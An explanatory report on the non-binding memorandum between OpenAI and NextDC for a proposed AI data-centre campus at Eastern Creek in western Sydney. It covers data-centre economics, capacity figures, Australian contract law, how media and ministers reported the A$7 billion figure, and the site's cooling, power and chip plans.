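# OpenAI's memorandum with NextDC for an AI campus in Sydney

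## Who are NextDC and OpenAI, and how does a data centre company make money?

NextDC is an Australian company that builds and runs data centres, which are large buildings that house computers and provide the power, cooling and security they need. OpenAI is the American company behind ChatGPT. On 5 December 2025 the two signed a memorandum of understanding, a written statement of their shared intentions, for an AI campus at S7, a site at Eastern Creek in western Sydney. NextDC would be the landlord and OpenAI one of the first tenants. Almost a year later, in its *FY27 Guidance Upgrade* (2026), NextDC listed S7 among the "uncontracted" projects it had put on hold. Why S7 still counted as uncontracted despite the memorandum depends on what a data centre company sells and when it gets paid.

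### What NextDC sells

NextDC is based in Brisbane and listed on the Australian Securities Exchange. It buys land, seeks planning approval, pays for the substation and grid connection, builds the data centre and equips it with generators and cooling. Customers pay to use the space and usually bring their own computers. On the larger sites, they also buy their own electricity.

NextDC's total revenue was A$496.5 million in the year to 30 June 2026 (FY26), according to its *FY26 Results Presentation* (2026). Subtracting direct costs of A$91.5 million, which rise with the electricity that customers use, left "net revenue" of A$405.0 million. About 9% of net revenue came from interconnection, the fees customers pay for links to each other and to telecoms networks. After the cost of running the buildings and the head office, A$248.8 million remained. NextDC calls this Underlying EBITDA, which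 means earnings before interest, tax and the wearing out of its assets, with some one-off items removed. In the same year the company spent A$3,397 million on capital works, nearly fourteen times as much. A data centre company growing this fast relies on borrowed money and new shares. NextDC did report a profit after tax of A$82.1 million, but only with the help of a change in how it values two of its sites. Under the previous year's accounting, it would have made a pre-tax loss of A$108.4 million.

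Others in the industry evidently see value in those assets. In November 2026 Goodman Group, an Australian property company, and Digital Realty, an American data centre operator, announced a 9.9% interest in NextDC, which replied with its *Response to Statement by Goodman Group & Digital Realty* (2026).

NextDC names its sites by city and number, with S for Sydney, M for Melbourne and KL for Kuala Lumpur. The numbers do not follow the order in which the sites open. In August 2026, S6 was operating, S4 was under construction, and S5 and S7 were waiting for planning approval.

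### Why capacity comes in megawatts

Unlike office landlords, who charge by the square metre, data centre operators sell IT load, which is the power available to the computers themselves, excluding cooling and other overheads. They do this because a building usually reaches the limit of the electricity it can deliver to the computers before it runs out of floor space. Nearly all of that electricity turns into heat, so the IT load also determines how much cooling the building needs. IT load is measured in megawatts (MW, millions of watts), and a thousand megawatts make a gigawatt (GW).

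AI has made floor area an even poorer guide, because AI chips draw far more power per rack than ordinary servers. NextDC raised the planned capacity of S4 to 365MW in 2026, and its chief executive, Craig Scroggie, explained on the August results call that the company expected to get more billable power from the same footprint (NextDC, *Q4 FY2026 Earnings Call Transcript*, 2026). The company's revenue figures are consistent with this. Between FY24 and FY26, annual revenue per megawatt fell by about a fifth, from A$4.9 million to A$3.9 million, while revenue per square metre fell by only about 9%. Dividing revenue per square metre by revenue per megawatt suggests that an average square metre in use carried about 2.7 kilowatts in FY24 and 3.1 in FY26.

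NextDC publishes four totals for its capacity in megawatts, each counting capacity at a different stage, and they differ widely.

| Measure | MW at 30 June 2026 | What NextDC counts |
|---|---|---|
| Planned | 3,030 | All IT power at operating sites, at sites under construction or with approval, and on land that has no planning approval yet |
| Built | 288 | The design power of data halls already fitted out |
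| Contracted | 740 | Binding customer contracts, including those that start later or grow in steps, but no options or reservations |
| Billing | 175 | Capacity that is bringing in revenue |

The 740MW is a "pro forma" number: it is the total that NextDC disclosed on 21 July 2026, three weeks after the balance date.

The planned total is the least certain figure because more than half of it comes from two sites that did not have planning approval in August, S7 at about 550MW and M5 in Melbourne at about 1,200MW. S7 counts only towards this total because the memorandum with OpenAI is not a binding customer contract.

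NextDC has contracted two and a half times the capacity it has built because it sells capacity before building it. Another 537MW was under construction at the end of June, which would be enough, with what is already built, to cover the contracts, at least in aggregate. The 113MW gap between built and billing capacity is also a matter of timing. For instance, NextDC handed over 42MW at its M3 site in Melbourne during the year, and the customer's payments had only begun to rise.

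A signed contract brings in no revenue until NextDC starts billing for the capacity. NextDC calls the contracted megawatts that it is not yet billing for its forward order book. This stood at 565MW in August, and NextDC expected all of it to be billing by the middle of 2030. In September 2026, Jemena, the company that distributes electricity to M3, suspended part of the works for a bigger supply, citing community opposition and the lack of consent from the local council. In *M3 Melbourne Power Delay and Revised FY27 Guidance* (2026), published on 21 October, NextDC moved the next increase in supply to the year ending June 2028 and took the affected contracts out of its forecast for the current year. They had accounted for about A$140 million of net revenue and about A$140 million of Underlying EBITDA. The two amounts are similar because a data centre has most of the same costs whether or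 not the customer is paying, so a dollar of delayed revenue reduces earnings by close to a dollar.

### Colocation and build-to-suit

For most of its history, NextDC's business was colocation, in which many customers share a building and some take as little as a quarter of a rack. The operator builds halls ahead of demand and then fills them. On the August call, Scroggie described this as designing "for an unknown future", because the returns were high but nobody could say how quickly a hall would fill or at what price.

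NextDC's record in the state of Victoria shows how a data centre company makes money when business goes well. Its first Melbourne data centre opened in the first half of FY13 (the 2013 financial year). In FY14, earnings from its Victorian facilities, before head office costs, were 48% of net revenue. By FY18 they were 83%, and revenue had grown from A$14.5 million to A$53.4 million. The buildings cost much the same to run half empty as full, so each new customer added mostly profit.

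In a build-to-suit deal, one customer, or a handful, signs before NextDC builds, and NextDC then builds to that customer's design. The initial term is 10 to 15 years, with options to extend to as many as 35. The customer pays less per megawatt than a colocation customer would. NextDC accepts the lower price because large halls with dense cooling cost less per megawatt to build, and because no capacity sits empty waiting for a buyer. It aims for a "yield on cost" (a facility's yearly earnings divided by its cost) of more than 10% on such projects, so a campus that cost A$1 billion would have to earn more than A$100 million a year.

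A data centre company can hardly build AI halls before it has tenants for them. Scroggie told analysts that every large buyer wants something different and that the chips the halls are designed for keep changing. He would not give even an average building cost per megawatt, because it depends on choices such as how much of the cooling is liquid and whether the site uses recycled water.

The shift is well advanced. In June 2026, cloud and AI customers held 95% of NextDC's contracted megawatts, and hyperscale customers, which buy on a very large scale, accounted for more than 70% of the capacity it was billing for. For accounting purposes, NextDC already treats M3, S4 and M5 as sites that it leases, or expects to lease, to a single customer each. Its finance chief, Oskar Tomaszewski, said S7 might well be treated the same way, though the company had not decided.

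Scroggie called the returns on build-to-suit "absolutely certain" once the contract and the building costs are in place. That seems too strong. The price is fixed, but NextDC carries all the construction risk, as he said on the same call, and the news about M3 came less than eight weeks later. The model also ties the owner to very few tenants. NextDC can re-let a rack if one of a thousand colocation customers fails, but if the only tenant of a 500MW campus fails, it is left with a building designed for somebody else. This is why Scroggie described credit quality, the likelihood that the customer can pay for the whole term, as the primary question about a deal.

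### Why OpenAI rents

OpenAI needs far more computing capacity than NextDC has built. *A business that scales with the value of intelligence* (2026), by OpenAI's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, puts the company's capacity at 0.2GW in 2023, 0.6GW in 2024 and about 1.9GW in 2025. The 2025 figure is more than six times all the capacity NextDC had built by mid-2026, although the two companies may not measure power in the same way. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose about as fast over those years, from US$2 billion to more than US$20 billion. Friar argued that more computing capacity would have brought in more customers sooner. Revenue also pays for capacity, so three yearly figures cannot show which drove the other, but OpenAI plainly assumes in its planning that capacity comes first.

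Owning all of it would tie up large sums in buildings and chips. Friar wrote that OpenAI keeps its balance sheet light by "partnering rather than owning", spreads its contracts over several providers and types of hardware, and commits money in stages as demand appears. She explained in OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) that a company has to plan AI infrastructure years before it needs it, while models and customers' habits change much faster. Renting passes part of the risk of a wrong guess to someone else.

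By August 2026, the partners listed in Friar's *The full stack behind abundant intelligence* (2026) included Microsoft, the chipmaker Nvidia, Amazon's cloud business, Oracle, CoreWeave and SoftBank. That month OpenAI also signed a 20-year lease on a campus in Ohio that SB Energy, a SoftBank company, will own and operate, as Deutscher (2026) reported in *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank's SB Energy*. When the Ohio talks first became public, Hsiao (2026) described a pivot from building to renting in *OpenAI reportedly nears 10GW Ohio lease with Nvidia backing*. OpenAI is generally moving in that direction, but "pivot" overstates the change, because the company is also designing and developing its own data centre in Georgia and contracting for 3.2GW of power there, as it announced in *Building AI infrastructure with the Effingham County community*. It has also designed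 its own chip. By July, its stated policy was to "own, partner, or buy", whichever makes the most economic sense.

OpenAI is an awkward tenant for a landlord because it wants to commit in stages and keep its choice of suppliers open. Under build-to-suit, NextDC wants a single commitment of 10 to 15 years before it starts building. The Ohio lease shows that OpenAI will sign for that long when the terms suit it, so the two aims can be reconciled, but someone has to bear the risk that OpenAI prefers not to take.

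### Training and inference

AI companies use computers for two different jobs, training and inference. To train a model, engineers feed it huge quantities of text and other data and gradually adjust billions of internal numbers, over weeks or months, until its output is good enough. Inference is the use of the finished model, such as when somebody asks ChatGPT a question and chips run the model to produce the answer.

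Training and inference suit different buildings. The chips in a large training run constantly exchange results, so they need to be close together and connected by very fast links, but they can be far from users. Inference consists of many separate requests, so operators can spread it over many places. It benefits from being near the people waiting for answers and the data those answers draw on. Friar wrote in January 2026 that OpenAI trains its most advanced models on premium hardware and serves high-volume work on cheaper machines.

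NextDC's case to investors is based on inference, which means running models that have already been trained. Its sites are in or near the big cities, close to the companies and government departments whose data the models would use. Scroggie said in August that every AI deployment in Australia was for inference rather than training. He attributed this to unchanged regulation of training, but did not say which rules he meant. If S7 were also used only for inference, the campus would run models that OpenAI had trained in other countries.

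### OpenAI for Countries

The Sydney plan is part of a wider programme. In January 2025 OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank announced Stargate, a project to build AI data centres in the United States. Four months later *Introducing OpenAI for Countries* (OpenAI, 2025) offered foreign governments similar projects, coordinated with the US government. OpenAI would help a country build data centres within its borders, so that sensitive data could stay there, and would provide a version of ChatGPT adapted to the country's language and culture. It would also keep developing security controls for its models and the buildings that house them, and work with local investors to raise a national start-up fund. Partner countries would invest in expanding Stargate worldwide and therefore, according to OpenAI, in continued American leadership in AI. OpenAI initially aimed for ten projects with individual countries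 or regions.

What OpenAI offers varies by country. Jason Kwon, an OpenAI executive, told Fortune (2025) that the company's job was to listen to what each government wanted to achieve. The plan for the United Arab Emirates, an early partner, included nationwide access to ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate UAE*. Fortune also reported that people in the United States who take a hard line on China had criticised the Middle Eastern projects.

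Australia followed with the first programme in the Asia Pacific. *Introducing OpenAI for Australia* (OpenAI, 2025) announced training in AI skills with three large employers, support for start-ups, and the memorandum with NextDC. The May 2025 offer had been addressed to governments, but the Australian memorandum was between two companies. Although OpenAI named government work among the uses it foresaw for S7, the memorandum did not commit any government to buying capacity there.

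## What did the two companies agree on 5 December 2025?

As far as outsiders can tell, the memorandum did not commit OpenAI to buying capacity either. Neither company has published the document. The public record consists of two stock exchange releases from NextDC, a page on OpenAI's website (dated 4 December because of the time difference with the United States) and executives' remarks at the launch.

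### What the companies published

NextDC lodged its first release at 8:24am, before the market opened, according to the investment website InvestSMART (2025). That three-sentence release, *Building the Next Generation of Sovereign AI infrastructure in Australia* (2025), announced that NextDC had agreed a memorandum with OpenAI, and that the two would plan, develop and operate an AI campus and a "GPU supercluster" at S7. A GPU supercluster is a very large number of AI chips networked to work as one system. NextDC promised more information "as and when appropriate". It gave no price, capacity in megawatts or dates, and did not say whether the memorandum was binding.

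Later that day NextDC put out a longer release, *NEXTDC to Join OpenAI in Australia as an Infrastructure Partner* (2025). In it, NextDC added that it expected to deliver the first phase of S7 in the second half of 2027, subject to approvals. The release also covered the cooling system and the kinds of work the campus would handle, and named several Australian organisations that already use OpenAI's products. NextDC did not say in either release that OpenAI would be a customer of S7.

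Only OpenAI said that, writing on its own page that it "intends to be an initial offtaker with the option to scale over time". An offtaker is a customer that agrees to take and pay for a facility's capacity. The careful wording states an intention without making a promise. It leaves room for other initial offtakers and for a small purchase, and it lets OpenAI expand without obliging it to. OpenAI had settled on this wording by the evening before. The draft it sent to ministers' offices on 4 December, which is among the emails that the Department of Industry, Science and Resources (DISR, 2026) released under freedom of information law, has a passage on S7 that matches the published one.

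Between them, the companies left out most of what a lease would contain:

- how many megawatts OpenAI would take, and when
- what it would pay
- how long it would stay
- whether OpenAI could negotiate with other Australian operators in the meantime, or NextDC could offer S7 to somebody else
- when the memorandum expires
- what has to happen before either company must sign anything further

At the launch, NextDC's chief executive, Scroggie, told a reporter that OpenAI had not yet determined how much computing power it would buy from NextDC and had not made any investment commitments, according to Capital Brief's *NextDC, OpenAI's $7b deal faces energy uncertainty*. This means the companies had not agreed on a volume, rather than agreeing on one and keeping it confidential.

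### Can a memorandum of understanding be binding?

Businesses often sign a memorandum before they have worked out the terms, but it can still be legally binding. Under Australian law, a document is a contract, whatever its title, if the parties have agreed on the essential terms, each side gives something in return for the other's promise, and their words and conduct show that they meant to create legal obligations. In many memorandums, the parties state that the document is not binding, or that only certain parts are, typically those on confidentiality, exclusivity and the cost of preparatory work.

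The leading case is *Masters v Cameron*, which the High Court of Australia decided in 1954. The buyers of a farm had paid a deposit and signed a short agreement that was subject to a formal contract acceptable to the seller's solicitors. The court distinguished three situations. The parties may intend a binding contract straight away and want to restate it more fully later. They may have a binding contract but agree that some part of it can wait until they sign the formal version. Or they may intend no contract at all until they sign. The court put the farm sale in the last group, so the buyers were free to withdraw. Courts in New South Wales have since recognised a fourth situation, in which a short agreement binds at once and the parties expect to replace it with a longer one containing extra terms.

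The memorandum for S7 very likely does not oblige OpenAI to take capacity, assuming Australian law governs it. A court cannot enforce a lease of an unknown number of megawatts at an unknown price, and according to Scroggie the number of megawatts was still open. This is an inference, since the text is not public, and some clauses, such as any on confidentiality, may well bind. In a paper that Australia's Department of Finance released, officials described OpenAI's July 2025 memorandum with the British government as "non-binding, non-exclusive". That is weak evidence about what OpenAI would sign with a landlord, because the British memorandum is with a government and covers matters such as sharing technical information with the UK AI Security Institute.

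Negotiations can also create obligations before there is a contract. In *Coal Cliff Collieries v Sijehama* (1991), a dispute over a planned coal-mining venture, the New South Wales Court of Appeal accepted that a promise to negotiate in good faith can be enforceable, although it refused to enforce the one in that case. *Waltons Stores v Maher* (1988) is closer to NextDC's business. A landowner who believed that a retail chain was about to complete a lease demolished a building and began a new one to the chain's design. The chain knew this, kept quiet and then pulled out, and the High Court upheld an award of damages against it. NextDC would struggle to make that argument about S7, because its chief executive had said publicly that OpenAI had not decided how much to buy. The case shows why both sides of a build-to-suit project should want a signed contract before construction starts.

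### From memorandum to billing

A memorandum comes several steps before any income. The sequence varies, and a large customer may skip the reservation or hold its options inside a contract it has already signed, but it usually runs roughly like this:

| Step | What the customer has promised | Where it shows in NextDC's figures |
|---|---|---|
| Memorandum | Usually no purchase | Nowhere; the site counts only as planned capacity |
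| Reservation or option | At most a fee, in return for a claim on future capacity | Left out of contracted utilisation |
| Signed contract | To take and pay for a set number of megawatts for a set term | Contracted utilisation and the forward order book |
| Construction | The same, while NextDC spends the money | Capital spending; the megawatts stay in the forward order book |
| Handover and billing | Payment, often rising in stages | Billing utilisation and revenue |

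In December 2025 the agreement over S7 was at the memorandum stage. OpenAI's "option to scale" is probably not an option in the table's sense, because the companies had not agreed on an initial quantity to scale up from.

Four days earlier, by contrast, NextDC had announced contracts that customers had already signed. Its *Contracted Utilisation and Capex Guidance Update* (2025) reported that new contracts had added 71MW since June, bringing its contracted utilisation to 316MW and its forward order book to 205MW. The company raised its forecast of capital spending for the year by A$400 million, to between A$2.2 billion and A$2.4 billion, partly to build the capacity those customers had ordered. It expected the order book to turn into billing between FY26 and FY29.

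The two releases about OpenAI changed none of these numbers. A binding order for the whole of S7, at about 550MW, would have exceeded everything NextDC then had under contract. Australian listing rules require a company to disclose information promptly if a reasonable person would expect it to have a material effect on the share price. The rules exempt incomplete, confidential negotiations, but a signed order of that size would be very hard to leave out of an announcement about the same customer and site. NextDC announced no volume, which is good evidence that no such order existed.

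Customers who had already signed by December 2025 might not be paying for all their capacity until the end of FY29, in the middle of 2029. At S7, NextDC hoped to agree a contract, obtain approval and finish a first phase within about two years.

### Where the A$7 billion came from

Company statements are the source for the location, the plan for an AI campus, the 2027 target and OpenAI's intention to become a customer, but not for the price or the claim that OpenAI had committed itself.

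News reports and government releases put the value of the project at A$7 billion, but the figure does not appear in either of NextDC's releases or on OpenAI's page. An article carried by Kalkine, a financial website, credited it to the Australian Financial Review and said a NextDC spokesperson had declined to provide further details. Dawn's *ChatGPT maker strikes deal on $4.6bn AI centre in Australia* (2025) attributed it to the Australian government. Federal ministers Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton used the figure in *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, which said the partnership "will see" an A$7 billion data centre built at S7. The NSW Government's *Minns Labor Government welcomes OpenAI’s investment to NSW* gave the same figure but called the project a "proposal".

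It is unclear whether the newspaper or the ministers had the number first, and neither government named a source for it. The drafts that OpenAI emailed to ministers' offices the day before contain no price, but one of the companies could have supplied it another way. For example, DISR's emails show that OpenAI also sent a confidential brief that morning. The closest thing to a company figure on the day was Scroggie's remark at the launch that the project was "billions in investment", reported in iTnews' *NEXTDC to build AI campus and GPU "supercluster" in Sydney*.

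Brandon How reported a more precise figure, A$7.6 billion, in *NextDC confirms OpenAI partnership on $7.6b Sydney AI data centre build*, a news brief for Capital Brief. He listed OpenAI's statement and the stock exchange as his sources, but the number is not in what either company published that day. He also wrote that NextDC had previously expected S4 and S7 together to cost upwards of A$15 billion. Half of that is A$7.5 billion, so How's figure may derive from the older guidance, and A$7 billion may be a rounder version of the same estimate, though this is a guess. The ministers did not explain whether their A$7 billion covers the chips as well as the buildings, which makes a large difference to what it would buy.

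The word "deal" was more misleading than the number. It appeared in the title of the federal release and in several headlines, including Capital Brief's headline on the story in which Scroggie explained that OpenAI had not committed to anything. OpenAI had not promised any cash, but the New South Wales release was headed "OpenAI's investment", and The Market Online, a share-market news site, wrote of a "monster cash injection" that would let NextDC build more data centres.

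Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, went further. It reported that OpenAI "will be the first major customer" and said it "understands" that OpenAI's commitment would provide enough demand to make the project economically feasible, but it named no source. Sydney Build Expo, a construction trade show, then repeated the claim in *OpenAI Becomes Foundational Customer for $7b NextDC AI Data Centre*, crediting Information Age. Somebody at one of the companies may have told Information Age this in private. But Scroggie's account is better evidence, because he was speaking under his own name and had a strong commercial reason to promote OpenAI's commitment if there was one.

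### The launch and the market's reaction

OpenAI had been lobbying the federal government for months. According to emails that DISR released, a lobbyist wrote to the industry minister, Tim Ayres, in May 2025 to ask for a meeting with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, about OpenAI for Countries. In June the department briefed Ayres that the programme required participating nations to invest in Stargate, and said it supported "further consideration" of Australia taking part. Neither company mentioned any Australian investment in Stargate in December. On 1 December, Ayres's office sent OpenAI an embargoed copy of the government's National AI Plan, a day before its release.

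Ayres appeared with Kwon and Scroggie at the launch in Sydney that Friday. In the ministers' joint release, he called this kind of partnership "critical" to creating good jobs in construction, engineering and manufacturing, and the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, called the news "a terrific outcome for our economy". Scroggie said the campus would show that Australia could lead in digital infrastructure and AI. Kwon hoped it would send the market "a pretty clear signal" that there was more to build. The ministers also made the energy arrangements sound further along than they were. They wrote that long-term agreements for new renewable power would supply the site, while Scroggie was telling Capital Brief that NextDC had not yet gone to the market for them.

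The memorandum was one part of OpenAI for Australia, and the rest of the package did not depend on S7. OpenAI promised AI training for more than 1.2 million people with the Commonwealth Bank and the retailers Coles and Wesfarmers. About a million of them are small-business customers of the bank, which undertook only to make the courses available to them. The others are staff of the two retailers. The package also included a programme with the venture capital firms Blackbird, Square Peg and AirTree that offered start-ups up to US$15,000 each in credits for OpenAI's models, along with mentoring and an annual Founder Day.

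NextDC's shares stood at A$13.44 when it lodged the first release. By 10:12am they had risen as much as 10.9%, to A$14.90, their highest since 13 November, while the wider market was slightly down, Tanishk and Srivastava reported for Reuters. Michael McCarthy, who runs the trading platform Moomoo in Australia and New Zealand, told them that the "guaranteed revenue stream" would probably have investors queueing to get involved. Neither company's public statements guaranteed any revenue. McCarthy also warned that investors' enthusiasm could fade, and named power costs and copyright disputes over OpenAI's models as possible problems. By early afternoon the shares were up only 4.1%, according to Dawn.

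## What would be built at Eastern Creek?

S7 is still only a plot of land, but NextDC has published a few details of its plans for the site, and its planning application contains more.

### The site

NextDC agreed to buy land at Eastern Creek in October 2024, according to its announcement *S7 Development* (2024). The price was A$353 million for several lots totalling 25.8 hectares, according to Business News Australia's *NEXTDC pays $353m for Western Sydney site*. Eastern Creek is about 45km west of central Sydney and 8km from S4, which NextDC is building in Horsley Park.

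The land costs A$13.7 million a hectare, which works out to about A$0.6 million per megawatt over 550MW, a small fraction of what the buildings would cost. Access to electricity matters more to a data centre company than the price of land, and NextDC noted in its release that a major substation is close by.

Other operators have chosen the same part of Sydney. Baxtel's *NextDC*, a directory entry, lists data centres belonging to AirTrunk and DCI within 6km of S7. Goodman, the property company that announced an interest in NextDC in November 2026, has proposed its own 500MW campus in Eastern Creek, according to Oladimeji (2026) in *NextDC Unveils 612MW S7 Data Centre, OpenAI Stargate Set to Be Customer*. In the first half of 2025, Sydney's working data centres had a total of 757MW of IT capacity, according to figures from the property consultancy Knight Frank in The Urban Developer's *NEXTDC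 Plans $7bn AI Campus at Western Sydney Site*. At 550MW, S7 would add nearly three quarters as much again.

### 550, 612 or 650 megawatts?

Three capacity figures for S7 are in circulation, and only one of them clearly means IT load.

NextDC's web page for the site, *S7 Sydney Data Centre*, lists 550MW of "IT Capacity". The company's results slides of August 2026 give "~550MW+" without that label, but the totals in the slides suggest that this is also IT capacity. NextDC put its total planned IT power in New South Wales and Canberra at 1,139MW. S3, S4, S5 and S6 account for about 539MW of this, so 550MW for S7 would leave about 50MW for the company's older sites. If S7's IT capacity were 612MW or 650MW, the five Sydney sites alone would exceed the total.

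The 612MW figure comes from the planning application. *NEXTDC S7 Data Centre, Eastern Creek*, an entry on the NSW Planning Portal, the state's website for development proposals, lists it as "operational capacity" without defining the term. The portal doesn't use a standard measure either, and its entry for the second phase of S4, *NEXTDC S4 Data Centre Phase 2, Horsley Park*, gives "maximum power consumption" instead. The 612MW could therefore be a higher estimate of the IT load, or it could be 550MW for computers plus 62MW for cooling and everything else.

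The third figure, 650MW, appeared in the press on the day of the launch. How described it as a possible "total power capacity", subject to further planning, and w.media's *OpenAI and NextDC unveil AUD 7bn plan for sovereign AI campus* (2025) used it as the size of the campus, while iTnews reported 550MW. On the NextDC results call in August 2026, Scroggie also put S7 at 650MW. He mentioned it alongside M5's 1,200MW "of IT load", so he probably meant IT load for both, even though his slides that day gave the lower figure. NextDC may expect to get more computing power out of the same buildings, as it has already done at S4, which would explain the difference. 550MW is the safer figure to use until NextDC publishes a higher one.

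### From the chip to the open air

An ordinary rack, the cabinet that holds the computers, draws a few kilowatts, and an operator can cool it by blowing chilled air through the room. NextDC sorts its contracts by power density, and its top band starts at 9kW a rack. Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, which holds 72 AI chips in one rack, draws roughly 140kW and gives off as much heat as about 70 domestic fan heaters.

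Air cannot practically carry that much heat out of such a small space. A moving fluid removes heat equal to its mass flow times its specific heat times its rise in temperature. If the fluid warms by 10°C, removing 140kW takes nearly 12 cubic metres of air per second, a wind of 30km/h or more through every cabinet. About 3.3 litres of water per second would remove the same heat.

Engineers cool the chips with liquid. A metal plate with fine channels sits on each processor, and pumps push coolant through the channels to pick up the heat. The warm coolant flows to a heat exchanger, where the heat passes through thin metal walls into a second circuit of water, which carries it outdoors. The coolant then returns to the chips. The loop is called "closed" because the same liquid keeps circulating, so the operator fills it once and tops it up occasionally. Air still cools parts of the rack that have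 no plates.

The site's water use depends on how it releases heat outdoors. Evaporating water removes heat with little electricity but consumes the water. Dry cooling, in which fans blow air over coils like those in a car radiator, uses hardly any water on site but more electricity. Generating that electricity can use water elsewhere, as Pursuit's *What AI data centres really mean for Australia's water supply* points out.

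In December 2025 NextDC promised "closed-loop" liquid cooling that would need no ongoing supply of drinking water. This still allowed it to evaporate recycled water in the outdoor stage of cooling, and planning documents from April 2026 show that NextDC hoped to do so. By July it had dropped the idea. Kaye and Qiu reported for Reuters that month that the necessary pipeline had no planning permission and that NextDC would use fans to remove the heat instead. NextDC declined to tell them whether this would use more energy. Sarvaesh Mohan, an analyst at the consultancy DCByte, said that it would, based on present information.

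He is very likely right, though the size of the penalty depends on the temperature of the coolant. Dry cooling works only while the coolant is hotter than the air outside. Nvidia designs its newest racks to accept coolant at up to about 45°C, well above the air temperature on most days. But summer days in western Sydney can pass 40°C, and with so little margin an operator may have to run refrigeration machines as well.

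The industry measures this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), a site's total electricity use divided by the electricity its computers use. Kaye and Qiu found that New South Wales wants S7 to commit to a limit of 1.3. At that limit, a site with 550MW of computers would draw 715MW, including 165MW for cooling and other overheads. If the application's 612MW is the total draw, the PUE would be only 1.11. That might have been achievable with recycled water, but it would be harder with fans alone.

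NextDC has used the waterless method before. In a 2025 sustainability report, which Kaye and Qiu cite, the company said it had cooled 50MW of computing this way, about a tenth of what S7 would need.

### Backup power

If the grid fails, batteries keep the computers running while diesel generators start up. The application for S7 includes 340 generators, fuel storage and a substation on the site. NextDC's *Backup Power Report* for S4 explains why the company chose diesel over the alternatives it considered. The generators there would be in soundproofed enclosures, and NextDC would limit how often it tested them.

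S7 would have one generator for every 1.8MW of its 612MW. The NSW Planning Portal lists another proposal in western Sydney, the 1GW Mamre Road campus at Kemps Creek, with 852 generators, or one for every 1.2MW. NextDC may plan to use bigger generators or keep fewer spares. It may also leave some of the computers at S7 without backup, which a tenant might accept for work it can pause or move elsewhere.

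### The network between racks

Copper cables connect the 72 chips in one of Nvidia's large racks so closely that software can treat them almost as a single processor. Optical fibre connects the racks to each other through several layers of switches, so data from any chip can reach any other chip in a few hops. Light takes about five microseconds to travel a kilometre of fibre, so a site half a kilometre across adds very little delay. Linking S7 to S4, 8km away, would add at least 40 microseconds in each direction.

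The phrase "GPU supercluster" suggests a fast network across the whole campus. A large training run needs one, but inference does not, because a rack or a small group of racks can hold a complete copy of a model and answer requests while exchanging little data with other racks. If S7 does only inference, which is the work NextDC's case to investors rests on, OpenAI could save money with a lower-capacity network, and "supercluster" would overstate how closely the racks are connected. Neither company has published a network design that would show which kind is planned.

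### Two storeys or one?

The planning application is for three two-storey buildings. Oladimeji, who also worked from the planning documents, counted nine data centre buildings in three blocks. The two descriptions are consistent if each block is three buildings joined side by side.

On the August call, however, Scroggie said that NextDC's future gigawatt campuses would be single-storey and follow DSX, Nvidia's template for very large AI data centres. He argued that a single-storey building is quicker and more predictable to put up because, once the ground slab and buried services are in place, the builders do not have to work upwards and are less exposed to the weather. But it needs more land for the same floor area, which may be why the S7 application proposes two storeys.

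NextDC also wants to move much of the work off site. Factories would build equipment and pack it into container-sized modules, which crews at the campus would mostly just assemble. The company could shift modules between projects if one fell behind. Scroggie expected the off-site approach to cut the time needed to turn bare ground into a working facility from about 18 months to about nine, and he named S7 as one of the sites where it could improve returns.

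The nine months are a forecast. He said NextDC had not yet started a construction programme of this kind. James Druce, an analyst at the brokerage CLSA, told him on the same call that about half of projects worldwide were running more than six months late. Build-to-suit also limits how much a factory can make in advance, because the layout of S7 could still change once a tenant signs.

### How many chips would fit?

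A rough count can start from an assumed IT load of 550MW. If a tenth of that goes to network switches, storage and ordinary servers, 495MW is left for AI racks. The table uses assumed round numbers for the power each rack draws. Vera Rubin is Nvidia's 2026 successor to the GB300 generation.

| Nvidia rack | Assumed power per rack | Racks | AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| GB300 NVL72 | 140kW | about 3,500 | about 255,000 |
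| Vera Rubin NVL72 | 200kW | about 2,500 | about 178,000 |

The newer racks would hold fewer chips in total but do more computing, because each chip is considerably faster. Chip counts are therefore a poor way to compare data centres of different ages. The totals also depend on whether one counts chips or processor dies, since each of these chips contains two large dies.

If the IT load turned out to be 650MW, the campus could hold about 300,000 GB300-generation chips, or about 46,000 for every 100MW. A first phase would hold far fewer.

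### What A$7 billion would buy

The two published cost estimates work out to A$12.7 million per megawatt (Ayres and colleagues' A$7 billion over 550MW) and A$11.7 million per megawatt (How's A$7.6 billion over 650MW). Neither figure means much without a comparison. The Urban Developer gives round costs for two other NextDC sites, S3 in Sydney and M4 in Melbourne, and Oladimeji gives one for Goodman's proposal. ASX's *Funding future tech*, a feature on NextDC, puts S4 at A$8 billion.

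| Project | Reported cost | Capacity | Cost per MW |
|---|---|---|---|
| S7, ministers' figure | A$7bn | 550MW | A$12.7m |
| S7, How's figures | A$7.6bn | 650MW | A$11.7m |
| S3, opened in 2022 | A$1bn | 80MW | A$12.5m |
| M4, planned | A$2bn | 150MW | A$13.3m |
| Goodman's Eastern Creek campus, proposed | up to A$5bn | 500MW | up to A$10.0m |
| S4, under construction | A$8bn | 365MW | A$21.9m |

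S7 would cost about the same per megawatt as S3, an ordinary colocation building whose customers bring their own computers. This is good evidence that the A$7 billion covers the buildings, power and cooling but not the chips.

S4's cost does not fit the other figures. On the August call, Scroggie said the older estimate of A$15 billion for S4 and S7 together was still reasonable. Subtracting A$8 billion for S4 leaves A$7 billion for S7, which may be where the ministers' number came from. But S7 would then deliver 50% more capacity than S4 for less money. Factory methods and a bigger site might explain part of that gap, but probably not all of it. The A$8 billion may include equipment that the S7 estimate leaves out, or A$7 billion may be too low. At the two sites' average cost per megawatt, S7's share of the A$15 billion would be about A$9 billion.

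The chips would cost more than the buildings on almost any assumption. If a GB300 rack costs US$3.5 million and an Australian dollar is worth 69 US cents, filling the 495MW would cost about A$18 billion, two and a half times the ministers' figure for the whole project. A rack would have to cost less than about US$1.4 million for the chips to be the cheaper part. The split between building and contents is not exact, because NextDC sometimes pays for fit-out that a customer later reimburses. It expected to spend up to A$500 million this way across all its sites in FY27. Even so, a campus full of AI chips would cost perhaps A$25 billion, and the public figures cover little more than a quarter of that.

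### The schedule

In December 2025 NextDC aimed to deliver the first phase of S7 in the second half of 2027, but its August 2026 slides give S7's initial capacity as "TBD" and its status as "Design & Town Planning". The slides also list more than 130MW across the company as "in planning", the next work after what was already under construction. The remaining 115MW at S4 and an extra 15MW in Kuala Lumpur account for the 130MW, so the figure does not seem to include any of S7.

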